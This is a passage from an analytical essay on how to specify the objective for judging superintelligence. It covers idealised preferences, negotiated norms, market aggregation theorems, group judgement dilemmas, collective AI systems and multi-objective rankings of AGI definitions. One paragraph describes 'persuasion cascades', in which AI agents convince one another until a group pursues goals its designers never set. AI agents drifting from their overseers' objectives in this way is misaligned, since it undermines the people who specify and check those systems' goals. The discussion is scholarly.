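One reply is to restrict the target to what all reasonable procedures agree on. Ines's final value of k is either 50 or 200, depending on the order. After either order, she would choose the 10 severe patients if the wing could treat only 300 mild patients instead of 1,000, and the mild patients if it could treat 5,000. Her informed choice depends on the order only when the number of mild patients is between 500 and 2,000.

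Agreement of this kind would rule out many outcomes. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would devote his resources to eating bricks, and Arbital suggests that nearly all extrapolated humans might agree that they didn't want to be turned into paperclips. That would be enough to condemn a paperclip maximiser, but not to compare two well-meaning systems, one of which fills the wing with severe patients and the other with mild ones. Somebody must also decide which procedures are reasonable, and each one added can narrow the agreement but not widen it.

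People could instead choose their own procedures. This is close to Carlsmith's conclusion that idealised selves are advisers whom a person may follow or ignore, and that she partly creates her values by choosing among them. Ines might decide to see the clinic first and stand by the result. A reader who commented on his essay suggests proceeding in small steps, with the person approving each one before it is taken, but concedes that even simple steps involve value judgements. Choosing a procedure can give one person a determinate objective, but only after she has made her choices. Different people would choose different procedures, so humanity would still need a rule for combining the results.

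Yudkowsky also opposes starting from separate individuals because the programmers would have to fix, perhaps forever, the rules for how individuals affect one another, whereas a collective procedure could later hand control to individuals. He acknowledges that leaving the decision to humanity is itself a decision by the programmers.

The remaining option is to accept several outcomes. If different starting procedures lead to different results, each best by its own standard, Yudkowsky is content with any that gives people a good place to live. Carlsmith also suggests tolerance, since some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs that takes. In Ines's case, both outcomes are acceptable and her informed preferences do not rank them. Calling the outcomes equally good would be misleading because, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, slightly improving one would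 not settle the choice. The version of Ines who favours the severe patients would still do so with 1,001 mild patients on the other side.

### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong starting point. In their view, a list of preferences leaves out what matters most, the values and reasons from which people construct them. Better information can correct a preference that rests on ignorance. But it does not help when someone's values change through drift, by choice, or in response to oppressive or addictive surroundings, because the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones.

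Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also find it far from clear how to put coherent extrapolated volition into practice. They propose that each AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Humanity would then have many systems with different standards and would not need a single objective for one all-powerful system.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. Annotators in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally want it, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard. If so, it is more reasonable to treat disagreement between annotators as error in a reward model, since they are all trying to judge the same thing. But that defence fails if annotators have different ideas of harm, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that most annotators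 may overlook some forms of discrimination.

They suggest several norms for a general-purpose assistant. It should not claim to be certain of a person's values, and should let those values develop without manipulating them. It may refuse to help someone harm others. When a choice is hard, it should help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better.

These norms are more determinate than Ines's informed preferences in that an examiner could check whether an assistant had followed them without knowing the right value of k. A good assistant would tell her about both groups of patients, warn her that the order of her visits might affect her judgement, and leave the vote to her.

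But a system that allocates the beds can't leave the decision open. One familiar medical norm is to give priority to the sickest, and another is to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They conflict in exactly the cases where Ines's two verdicts differ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar conflict about a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy the stories, which favours letting the model write them, but a rule that respects ownership might give the copyright holders a veto.

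They say they cannot give a definitive list of norms even for assistants, and that society will have to decide collectively. They also note that conflicting moral premises may support several defensible sets of arguments. Negotiating norms is therefore difficult for some of the same reasons as combining preferences. But it is a smaller task, because people who disagree about the good life may still agree on what a tax adviser should never do, and they can set different rules for a tutor.

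Norms of this kind are more useful for identifying unacceptable conduct than for measuring excellence. Two medical assistants might both be honest and respect their patients' choices, while one diagnoses far more illnesses correctly. To call that assistant superhuman, an examiner needs a measure of success within the role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a journey, where people can easily weigh time against comfort. They think such rewards are unlikely to carry over to other contexts. The measure is therefore least reliable for the general systems people mean by superintelligence.

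Norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the argument of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and criticises methods whose training signal does not change after developers collect the data. A deployed model then pursues the preferences people had at that time, even as its users and the world change. A list of norms would also become outdated unless people revised it.

Regular revision would keep the standard current, but somebody would have to decide which changes to follow. A system that talks to millions of people may influence what they regard as good conduct. If it persuaded them to expect less privacy, for example, behaviour that failed the old standard might meet the updated one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to distinguish legitimate changes in people's values from illegitimate ones.

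## What firms, markets and groups of AI systems optimise

Bostrom's 2014 book defines collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, would vastly exceed that of any existing cognitive system. He distinguishes it from speed superintelligence, which thinks much faster than people do, and quality superintelligence, which thinks much better. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* explains that corporations come closest to the collective form, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than present human groups.

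An examiner judging a collective's performance has to decide whose objective to use. Suppose a county council sets up a bus company to take people where they need to go. The drivers want regular hours and the managers want promotion. The council fines the company for late departures, so the buses leave on time even when passengers are running towards the stop. An examiner could score the company on the goal the council gave it or on how well it satisfies the drivers and managers. But the goal that best fits the company's joint behaviour may be avoiding fines, because it does that most reliably.

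Scores can differ greatly depending on which of the three goals is used. A market usually has no founding purpose, so an examiner can use only the members' goals or whatever goal fits their joint behaviour.

### When consistent shoppers make an inconsistent crowd

Consumers who each maximise a utility function do not always behave, as a group, like a single consumer maximising one. An economy of two people can show this. Mara owns 35 kilos of oats and wants three kilos of oats with every litre of milk. Tom owns 35 litres of milk and wants three litres of milk with every kilo of oats. Neither has any use for extra oats or milk beyond their own preferred ratio. Both can buy and sell at market prices.

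| | Oats £2, milk £1 | Oats £1, milk £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 30 kg and 10 litres | 21 kg and 7 litres |
| Tom | 7 kg and 21 litres | 10 kg and 30 litres |
| Together | 37 kg and 31 litres | 31 kg and 37 litres |

Mara and Tom are each consistent in their choices. At either set of prices, the goods they choose together cost £105, while the basket they choose at the other prices would cost only £99. These combined choices fail Afriat's test, so a single shopper who preferred more to less could not have made them. They fail because Mara, the one who likes oats, gets richer when the price of oats rises.

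The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem shows how far such effects can go. It concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. When we add up the excess demands of many utility-maximising people, three features survive:

- A small change in prices causes only a small change in the total.
- The total is worth zero at the going prices, since people can spend only what their own goods are worth.
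- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Gérard Debreu proved in 1974 that, except at prices very close to zero, any pattern with these three features is the total excess demand of some economy whose members all have textbook preferences. Sonnenschein's *Market Excess Demand Functions* (1972) had already shown that the excess demand for a single good could follow any polynomial over some range of prices. A polynomial can rise and fall many times, so people might want more of a good as its price rose, then less, then more again.

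Macroeconomists commonly model all the consumers in a country as one "representative" consumer. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, used the results above to argue that this practice has no plausible formal justification. Economists wanted models with a single, stable equilibrium, which one textbook consumer guarantees but a group of consumers does not. For example, Mara and Tom's market is in balance when oats and milk cost the same, because together they then want exactly 35 of each. If oats become slightly more expensive, they want more oats than exist, which pushes the price up further.

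A representative consumer that fits the crowd's behaviour today may stop fitting it when something changes. Kirman cites a study of rules that limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. Such rules affect only some investors, so the representative that matched the market before the change no longer matches it afterwards. Worse, a representative can make exactly the same choices as the crowd and still have preferences that nobody in the crowd shares. In an example Michael Jerison constructed in 1984, the representative prefers situation A to situation B, while everyone it represents prefers B to A. This can happen because the representative's preferences come from total purchases, which do not show who gets what.

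An economist can assume these problems away, but the assumptions are very restrictive. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that a representative agent who inherits the structure of people's preferences exists only if, among other things, everybody's utility is linear in what they receive, so that a second unit of a good adds as much utility as the first.

The theorem shows what is possible, but real markets may not resemble the worst case. Kirman reports work by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont suggesting that diversity can make total demand more regular. In Grandmont's example, people's preferences are so widely spread that the market has a unique and stable equilibrium, even if individuals do not maximise anything and only stay within their budgets. In the limit, the crowd behaves like one consumer with a simple utility function, though Kirman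 adds that this consumer does not represent the people in any meaningful way. A collective's behaviour can therefore fit a clear objective that none of its members has.

### What a market equilibrium maximises

Other results seem to give the market an objective after all. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everybody's utilities, within the limits of what the economy can produce. The sum has the same form as Harsanyi's, but here the equilibrium determines the weights. A person's weight is 1 divided by their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more pound.

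The proof assumes that people always want more, that each extra unit is worth no more to them than the last, and that firms do not become more productive just by growing. It also assumes that nobody can influence prices. Negishi wanted the result to help prove that an equilibrium exists, and did not claim that the weights were fair.

Suppose one person has £90,000 to spend and another has £10,000, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of their spending. An extra pound is worth about 1/90,000 to the first person and 1/10,000 to the second, so their weights are in the ratio of 9 to 1. If a planner divided £100,000 between them to maximise

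9 ln(m₁) + ln(m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the amounts they receive, the first would get £90,000 and the second £10,000. With equal weights, each would get £50,000. In the two-consumer economy of *The Economy's Potential* (2022), likewise, a consumer's weight equals her share of total income.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, describe this as "one dollar one vote". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* says more bluntly that the desires of those with the least need get the greatest weight. As with Harsanyi's weights, the numbers depend on the units chosen for each person's utility, so doubling the second person's utilities would change the ratio to 18 to 1.

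Argenziano and Gilboa add that markets start from existing inequality rather than create it, because people trade what they already own. They imagine an economy whose only good is money. Nobody has anything to trade, so every distribution of the money is an equilibrium, and each one maximises some weighted sum. The weights only record who has the money, so it would be odd to interpret a large weight on one person as a goal of making that person rich.

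Negishi's result is compatible with the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem because its weights apply to only one equilibrium. If a legacy moves £30,000 from the first person to the second, the weights change from 9:1 to 6:4. Someone who took 9:1 as the market's fixed objective would wrongly expect the market to send the money back. Kirman makes the same point about economists who construct an individual to match a single equilibrium, since that individual's choices need not match the economy's in any other situation.

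A weighted sum is still a more informative standard of performance than the objectives that make a stone in a field perfectly efficient. An economy does not maximise any sum with positive weights if two people could both gain from a trade they haven't made. Real economies often fall short, for example when a factory does not pay for the damage its smoke does. But two economies that waste nothing can distribute goods very differently, and anyone ranking them has to choose the weights. Argenziano and Gilboa mention that some climate economists use Negishi's weights because equal weights would lead them to recommend an immediate transfer of wealth from rich regions to poor ones, whatever happened to the climate. That is a practical reason for choosing the weights, but it doesn't show that a climate policy should aim to preserve the present distribution.

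### Three judges and a contract

Firms, courts and committees, unlike markets, have procedures for making decisions as a body. Some of these procedures, such as majority voting, do not guarantee a single point of view.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. They all agree that he did if and only if the contract forbade a certain act and he performed it.

| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did he perform it? | Did he break the contract? |
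|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court could vote only on the premises and draw the conclusion from them, but it would then find a breach that two of its three judges deny. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would contradict premises that most of its judges accept. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that gives reasons for its decisions. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes a version in which three employees vote on whether to give up some pay.

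Better voting rules do not remove the problem. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) compares the dilemma with Arrow's theorem and discusses their general result that no procedure always produces consistent group judgements while meeting a few minimal conditions. Roughly, the procedure must accept any consistent set of views from each member, treat all members alike, and settle every question by the same rule. List's *The Logical Space of Democracy* (2011) describes a trilemma in which, for all but the simplest problems, a procedure can meet at most two of three requirements: coping with any variety of opinion, following the majority, and being collectively rational.

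List and Pettit conclude from this, in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, that a group can be consistent if it stops deciding each question by majority and instead reasons as a whole, for example by voting on premises and accepting what follows. Such a group can form judgements and aims, act on them, and correct itself when they conflict, which is much of what we expect from an agent. It will sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, so counting members' opinions on a question is not a reliable way to find the group's view on it.

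*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes that the dilemma shows groups have minds. Its empirical test found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It argues that the dilemma shows only that we expect more rationality from an individual than from a majority vote, which is a matter of designing institutions, not discovering new minds. An examiner does not need to settle this dispute, because a group that reasons in an organised way can be judged by its record of decisions and commitments, whether or not it has a mind.

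However, those commitments may depend on the order in which the group made them. Suppose the court takes one question at a time and never contradicts an earlier ruling. If it starts with the premises, it accepts both and has to find a breach. If it first votes that there was no breach, and then that the contract forbade the act, it has to rule that the defendant did not perform the act, although two of the three judges think he did. The same judges, voting by the same rule, can therefore reach two different sets of rulings, each of them consistent. A company that set its strategy in this way could have a definite objective, but that objective would depend on the order of its decisions as well as on its members' opinions.

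### Whether firms, markets and civilisation already qualify

Some writers think that superintelligence already exists in the form of organisations. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that corporations are artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents. Kuipers (2012) thought that the risk of a robot takeover was very small and that people should pay more attention to making corporations behave responsibly. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* adds that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations have a lot of optimisation power, especially if their computers count as part of them. It also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, that organisations are less versatile than humans.

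The fullest case against counting corporations as superintelligences is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, which divides tasks by whether many people can work on them at once. Boeing can design a far better aircraft than any one of its engineers could alone, so a corporation is strongly superhuman at tasks that can be shared in this way. Other tasks, such as playing Go, are harder to share. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would probably not have played much better than its best player, and so would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov once beat a team from around the world that voted on its chess moves.

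Corporate strategy seems more like Go than like aircraft design. Arbital suggests that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee, and often worse than their chief executive. Hiring more people also does not speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Because people do most of a company's thinking, the company can do little to improve the basic processes by which it thinks.

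Whether a corporation outperforms its best employee overall therefore depends on how much aircraft design counts compared with Go, the same weighting problem that arose for universal intelligence. The comparison is easier if superintelligence requires superhuman performance at virtually everything, because the corporation fails at tasks that can't be divided among its employees. It fails more clearly by the standard of Genewein and colleagues, who compare a system with the best that a large, well-coordinated group of human experts could do. A company staffed by people is itself a human group, so it can't far surpass every such group.

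Arbital also refers to a corporation's "pseudo-goals", because its members have different aims. An executive who fears prosecution may pass up a profitable crime. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, those who took the legal risk would not receive all the benefit. Even the employees of a tobacco company would object to a plan that turned them into paperclips. These limits on the pursuit of profit are reassuring, but they also make a company's performance harder to score, because declining the crime fails to maximise profit but serves its most influential member's aim of staying out of prison.

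Markets have a better claim to superintelligence in one narrow domain, predicting short-term share prices. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the stock market does this across a huge range of companies far better than any individual can. Anyone who finds an error can profit by trading on it, which moves the price and corrects the error. Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years from an investment in Bank of America, but he was right about one company among thousands. If someone regularly knew much better than the market, they could make an enormous amount of money very quickly, but nobody makes money that way.

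A market can predict well without an agreed goal, because predictions can be checked against what happens. The traders need not care about accuracy, and many just want to be rich. Their skill at prediction does not carry over to the companies whose shares they trade. Arbital notes that a company's share price often falls right after the company does something foolish, so traders can recognise the mistake without being able to prevent it. A market also steers, by directing money towards some businesses and away from others, and we do need an objective to judge how well it does this.

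Human civilisation is the broadest collective. It makes vaccines and microchips, which no person could make alone, and it easily outperforms a small band of hunter-gatherers at most tasks. Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to vastly outperform every existing system, so civilisation does not qualify, because it is one of those systems. It also has no single set of aims. It has nearly eliminated polio and has warmed the climate, and it would be hard to say which it did better without first deciding what civilisation is for.

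Psychologists have avoided this difficulty by testing groups in the laboratory. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups a range of tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and the researchers called the common element a collective intelligence factor. Later researchers have disagreed about how much of this factor comes from the intelligence of the individual members. In these experiments, the researchers chose the tasks and how to mark them, so they could measure how well a group pursued goals set by others, but not what it would have pursued if left alone.

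### Designing a collective for a given objective

Like those experimenters, engineers who build a collective out of machines can choose its objective in advance. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) develops a mathematical theory of how to design such a collective. Each agent behaves as if it were trying to maximise a private utility function. A separate function G, the world utility, rates the behaviour of the whole system. The designer starts with G and looks for private utilities that lead the agents to produce a high value of G.

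Suppose 100 robots clean an office building at night, and G is the number of clean rooms in the morning. The designer could reward each robot in one of three ways:

- One point for every room it cleans. If two robots clean the same room, both get a point, so neither has a reason to go and find a dirty one.
- The value of G itself. No robot can now gain at the expense of the others' work, but if the other 99 cause G to vary by ten rooms from night to night, a robot can hardly tell whether its own choice of room made a difference.
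- G minus what G would have been if that robot had stayed at its dock. A robot gets a point for each room that would otherwise have remained dirty, and nothing for repeating another robot's work.

The second method is the traditional one, which engineers call a team game. The third is an example of what Wolpert calls a Wonderful Life utility. He reports that in many experiments, private utilities of this general kind produced higher values of G than team games did, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

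A good private utility must never reward an agent for making the whole system worse. Wolpert calls a private utility g factored if

sign[g(z′) − g(z″)] = sign[G(z′) − G(z″)]

for any two outcomes z′ and z″ that differ only in what this agent does. Whatever raises the agent's own score then raises G, and whatever lowers one lowers the other. The third reward for the robots is factored because the amount it subtracts does not depend on the robot's own choice. The first is not, since a robot that repeats another's work gains a point and adds nothing to G.

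Wolpert measures an agent's intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1 by ranking its action against the others it could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. On one version of this scale, a robot scores 0.9 if its choice of room was at least as good as 90 per cent of its options. The score is relative to a utility function, so the same choice could score 0.9 for cleaning rooms and 0.1 for saving electricity.

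Even when perfectly intelligent agents in a factored system share an objective completely, they can perform badly if they fail to coordinate. Suppose two robots can each either sweep or help lift a cabinet that is too heavy for one. G is 5 if they both lift, 2 if they both sweep, and 0 if they do different things. When both are sweeping, either one would lower G by switching alone, so each has an intelligence of 1, even though G is 2 and could be 5. Wolpert allows for this when he says that such a system settles where no single agent can improve G, which need not be the best point overall.

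The theory assumes nothing about how the agents work inside, so it also applies to human economies. Someone could choose a G for a market, such as average lifespan, and examine how well traders' private goals serve it. A different G would give a different result, and the theory provides no basis for preferring one G to another.

### Superintelligence from many AI systems

Genewein and colleagues consider groups of AI systems as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. They allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances of a program working in parallel. Because they set a high human standard, they don't have to say exactly where an individual ends and a collective begins.

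Genewein and colleagues describe several forms such a group might take. One is a fully automated corporation, which could be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, with aims distinct from those of its component systems. Another is an economy of AI agents that trade and use prices and auctions to divide up work. In a more centralised version, an AI chief executive could communicate directly with every employee, which would remove much of the need for layers of management. Human companies need those layers partly because people exchange information slowly.

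It is uncertain how much better a group would perform than its individual members. In human organisations, the gains seem to come mainly from doing many things at once and combining different specialities. Copies of one language model can work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether they can get the benefits of diversity when only their prompts differ. Recent studies of how performance changes with the number of agents find a trade-off between speed and total computation, which depends on the group's structure and on how well the task divides. Boeing's aircraft and Microsoft's hypothetical game of Go differed in how well the task divides. On tasks that don't divide well, AI groups still have an advantage over companies, because their members can also become faster and more capable.

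Copies of one system share an objective if each is trying to bring about the same outcome in the world, such as more clean rooms. The only remaining problem is then coordination. But copies can also have conflicting objectives. If two identical assistants are each trying to book the last seat on a train for their own user, only one can succeed, even though they have the same program and similar instructions.

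An economy of such assistants need not behave like one large assistant either. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that total demand can take any of the forms that the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem allows, even when everybody has exactly the same preferences and their shares of income are arbitrarily close to equal, provided the shares are not all identical. An economy of AI agents could therefore behave strangely even if they were all copies of a single well-understood model, though the result does not show that real ones will.

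Another danger is that the members of a group will change one another's goals. Genewein and colleagues mention persuasion cascades, in which one agent convinces others, who convince more in turn, and list defending against them as an unsolved problem. After a cascade, a group might be pursuing a goal that neither its designers nor most of its members had at the start. An examiner would then record a failure if they scored the group on its original objective, but might record a success if they inferred its objective from its recent behaviour.

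If a market of AI agents met Negishi's conditions, it would maximise a weighted sum of the utilities the agents served. If the agents spent their users' money, the users with the most to spend would get the most weight. The operator could change the weights by giving every user the same budget of computing time instead, but would then be choosing part of the collective's objective.

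## Ranking systems across a set of objectives

An examiner who can't justify choosing one objective can keep several. The admissible set contains every objective that remains a reasonable candidate after she has considered all the evidence and arguments. System A dominates system B, and so ranks above it, if A does at least as well as B on every objective in the set and better on at least one. In the same sense, refusing to trade dominates paying for a series of trades that leaves a trader with what he started with.

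Dominance leaves some pairs of systems unranked, so the ordering is incomplete. Economists have long studied such orderings. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition. Amartya Sen later proposed that measurements of inequality keep the comparisons on which every reasonable criterion agrees and leave the others open.

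### Three hospital systems

Suppose inspectors mark three hospital systems out of ten on each of three objectives.

| | Treating patients | Short waits | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 |

A and C each beat B on all three objectives, so the hospital can reject B without deciding how much safety matters. A is ahead of C on the first two objectives but behind on the third, so neither dominates the other. They aren't tied either, because any improvement to C would then put it ahead. Raising C's safety mark from 5 to 6 would improve C but leave the pair unranked, just as adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg did not settle the choice between the egg and the wedding album.

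The hospital still has to buy one of them. Dominitz and Manski divide such decisions into two steps. The first, which almost all researchers accept, is to discard dominated options. The second is to choose among the rest, and they describe three criteria for doing so without claiming that any is the most intelligent. Their decision maker has a single objective but doesn't know which of several possible states of the world is true. The arithmetic is the same if we replace states with objectives.

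- The average. With equal weights, A scores 7.33 and C scores 5.67, so A wins.
- The worst case. A's lowest mark is 2 and C's is 5, so C wins.
- The smallest maximum regret. A system's regret on an objective is the gap between its mark and the best mark any available system gets. The best marks are 10, 10 and 5. A's regrets are 0, 0 and 3, and C's are 4, 4 and 0. A's largest regret is smaller, so A wins.

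The statistician Abraham Wald studied the worst-case criterion. Leonard Savage thought it too pessimistic and proposed regret in 1951. Dominitz and Manski find regret appealing because it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one, whatever the true state is.

All three criteria need a common scale. If the inspectors mark safety out of 100 instead of ten, A gets 20, B gets 10 and C gets 50. C now wins on the average, with 20.7 to A's 13.3. A wins on the lowest mark, with 10 to C's 6. C wins on regret because its largest is 4 and A's is 30. Every verdict has reversed, although no hospital system has changed. A and C still dominate B, and neither dominates the other, because dominance depends only on which system is ahead on each objective.

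Regret also depends on which other systems are for sale. Using marks out of ten again, suppose a fourth system gets 0, 0 and 7. The best mark for safety is now 7, so A's largest regret rises to 5 while C's stays at 4, and the hospital should switch from A to C. Arrow's independence condition was meant to exclude this kind of effect.

Replacing states with objectives changes what the weights mean. A farmer who gives a dry decade a probability of one third will eventually find out whether it was dry. A weight of one third on safety is a probability only if one of the objectives is the true one and we don't know which. Otherwise it expresses how much somebody cares about safety, and no later observation will correct it.

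Another way to rank A and C is to count the objectives on which each is ahead. A wins two to one, and the objectives need no common scale. This is majority voting with objectives as the voters, so it can produce Condorcet's cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) analyses AI benchmarks this way, treating measures such as accuracy, fairness and efficiency as voters on the models. It identifies conditions under which a consistent ranking is possible. One is that the models lie along a single line and each measure peaks at one point on it, as with the office workers and their preferred temperatures. This could be roughly true of models that differ mainly in size, if the largest are the most accurate and the smallest are the fastest. It is less likely for models with unrelated strengths.

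### How many objectives to admit

Adding an objective to the set can only remove rankings, unless it breaks a tie between systems that were equal on every other objective. If the inspectors add staff morale and give A 2 and B 3, A no longer dominates B. Suppose two systems are equally likely to be ahead on each objective, and the objectives are independent. With n objectives, the probability that one system dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 4 for three objectives and 1 in 512 for ten. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so dominance is more common than this, but the number of ranked pairs still falls as the set grows. In the extreme case of all computable environments, Leike and Hutter found that no policy dominates any other.

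Partial agreement about weights has the opposite effect. Let w be the weight on safety and let the other two objectives share the rest. A's lead over C is then

4(1 − w) − 3w = 4 − 7w,

so A is ahead whenever w is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If everyone accepts that safety deserves at most half of the weight, A ranks above C, and nobody has to name an exact figure. If some reasonable people would give it 60 per cent, the pair remains unranked. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes benchmarks with several criteria in similar terms. Users may ask for any set of weights from a given family, and each set puts the models in its own order.

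The ranking therefore depends on which objectives the examiner includes. Dominitz and Manski make a similar point about states of the world, and suggest that intelligence is, broadly, the ability to specify a realistic set of them. If the set is too small, some options will look dominated when they are not. If it is too large, the decision maker will keep options that credible information would have excluded. The same mistakes are possible with objectives. An examiner who forgets safety will rank A above C, and one who includes the objective of making patients wait as long as possible cannot rank A above B.

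Dominitz and Manski concede that asking for a "realistic" set is still vague, because the word "realistic" is vague. The right kind of data can shrink a set of possible states of the world. Data can also show that an objective rests on a factual mistake, but ruling out the wish for long waits requires a judgement about what is reasonable.

### Definitions built from lists of tasks

Many working definitions of AGI and superintelligence consist of a list of tasks and a rule for combining the results. The rule usually uses some form of dominance, average or worst case, and often more than one of these.

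Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known levels of AGI in 2023. As Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel summarise them in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is Competent if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. It is Expert at the 90th percentile, Virtuoso at the 99th and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the scheme in which artificial superintelligence means Superhuman performance by a general system. The chess program Stockfish is Superhuman but does not meet this definition because it is narrow.

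Percentiles put different tasks on a common scale, since the 90th percentile means the same thing for translation as for chess. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the levels as minimum performance thresholds across tasks, which makes them a worst-case criterion, although the words "most tasks" allow some failures. Percentiles can't distinguish between two systems that outperform every human at every task, so both reach the highest level, however much they differ in ability.

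Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This scale distinguishes between more systems, but number and variety can rank them differently. If one system has mastered ten medical tasks and another has mastered one task in each of six professions, the grader has to decide which is more general.

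*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent by averaging their results across ten domains, including mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory, each of which counts for 10 per cent. The tests are adapted from those that psychologists give to people. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent on processing speed and zero on storing long-term memories gets 9 points from the two domains, the same as one that scores 90 per cent on knowledge and zero on speed. Reynolds considers the lack of memory much more serious than the lack of speed, because a system that retains nothing from one session to the next lacks something essential to general intelligence.

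The weights affect lower scores, but with any positive weights, a system reaches 100 per cent only by getting full marks in all ten domains. People who disagree about the weights can therefore agree on whether a system has reached AGI by this definition, while disagreeing about which of two systems is closer to it.

Even with equal weights, there are many kinds of average. For scores x₁ to xₙ and an exponent p, the power mean is

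((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives more weight to a system's weakest scores, and the result approaches the worst score as p falls towards minus infinity. For the hospital systems, A leads by 7.33 to 5.67 when p is 1, but by only 5.85 to 5.65 when p is close to 0, which gives the geometric mean. When p is −1, C leads by 5.63 to 4.29. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares AI models across a range of such exponents. It argues for taking balance into account because a severe weakness in one faculty usually impairs a person's overall functioning. That is a good reason to choose a low p for a system that must work alone, but a weaker one if people can do the tasks the system is bad at.

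Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, comes close to defining superintelligence by dominance. One of his requirements is a statistically significant lead over groups of human experts in every family of tasks. For each family he calculates

m = (average score of the system − average score of the experts) / standard error of the difference,

and m must reach a threshold such as 2. (He also mentions a lead in 95 per cent of families, which on its own would let a system trail the experts in five families out of 100.)

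This margin measures how sure we can be that the system is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose its lead averages 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across tasks. With 25 tasks in the family, the standard error is 0.02 and m is 0.5, so the system fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.005 and m is 2, so the system passes with the same lead. Averaging within a family can also hide losses. A system could lead in medicine overall and still be worse than the experts at recognising skin diseases.

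Chojecki has further requirements, one of which uses weights again. The system must make a large advance on a combined index, a weighted geometric mean of ten qualities such as planning, memory and cost-effectiveness. By default, the ability to revise itself has a weight of 1.5, physical skill 0.5, and the others 1.

A definition in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) is even closer to plain dominance. To be superhuman, an AGI must outperform a representative human in at least one game and do no worse in the others. Human experts must also judge its strategy to be at least average in every game. The paper includes this last condition partly because "superhuman" has no clear meaning in games where one player's gain need not be another's loss. In a wage negotiation, for example, if a player always gets the better of the other side, nobody may be willing to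 deal with that player again.

Under the first two conditions alone, a system that equals people at everything and beats them only at draughts would count as superhuman. A superintelligence should be far better than people, but dominance does not measure how far ahead a system is. An examiner can address this by raising the human standard. If the system still dominates a team of thousands of experts with ten years to work, it is far ahead of any individual, and the examiner does not have to compare a lead in medicine with a lead in law. The high human standard that Genewein and colleagues set has this advantage.

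Genewein and colleagues also require superhuman abilities across "virtually all" tasks. Strict dominance would be too demanding, because a machine far ahead on every other task would fail if some human were slightly better at a single trivial one. "Virtually" allows exceptions but doesn't specify which tasks they can be. Ten exceptions on a list of 1,000 tasks could all be juggling tricks, or they could include noticing when a patient is lying.

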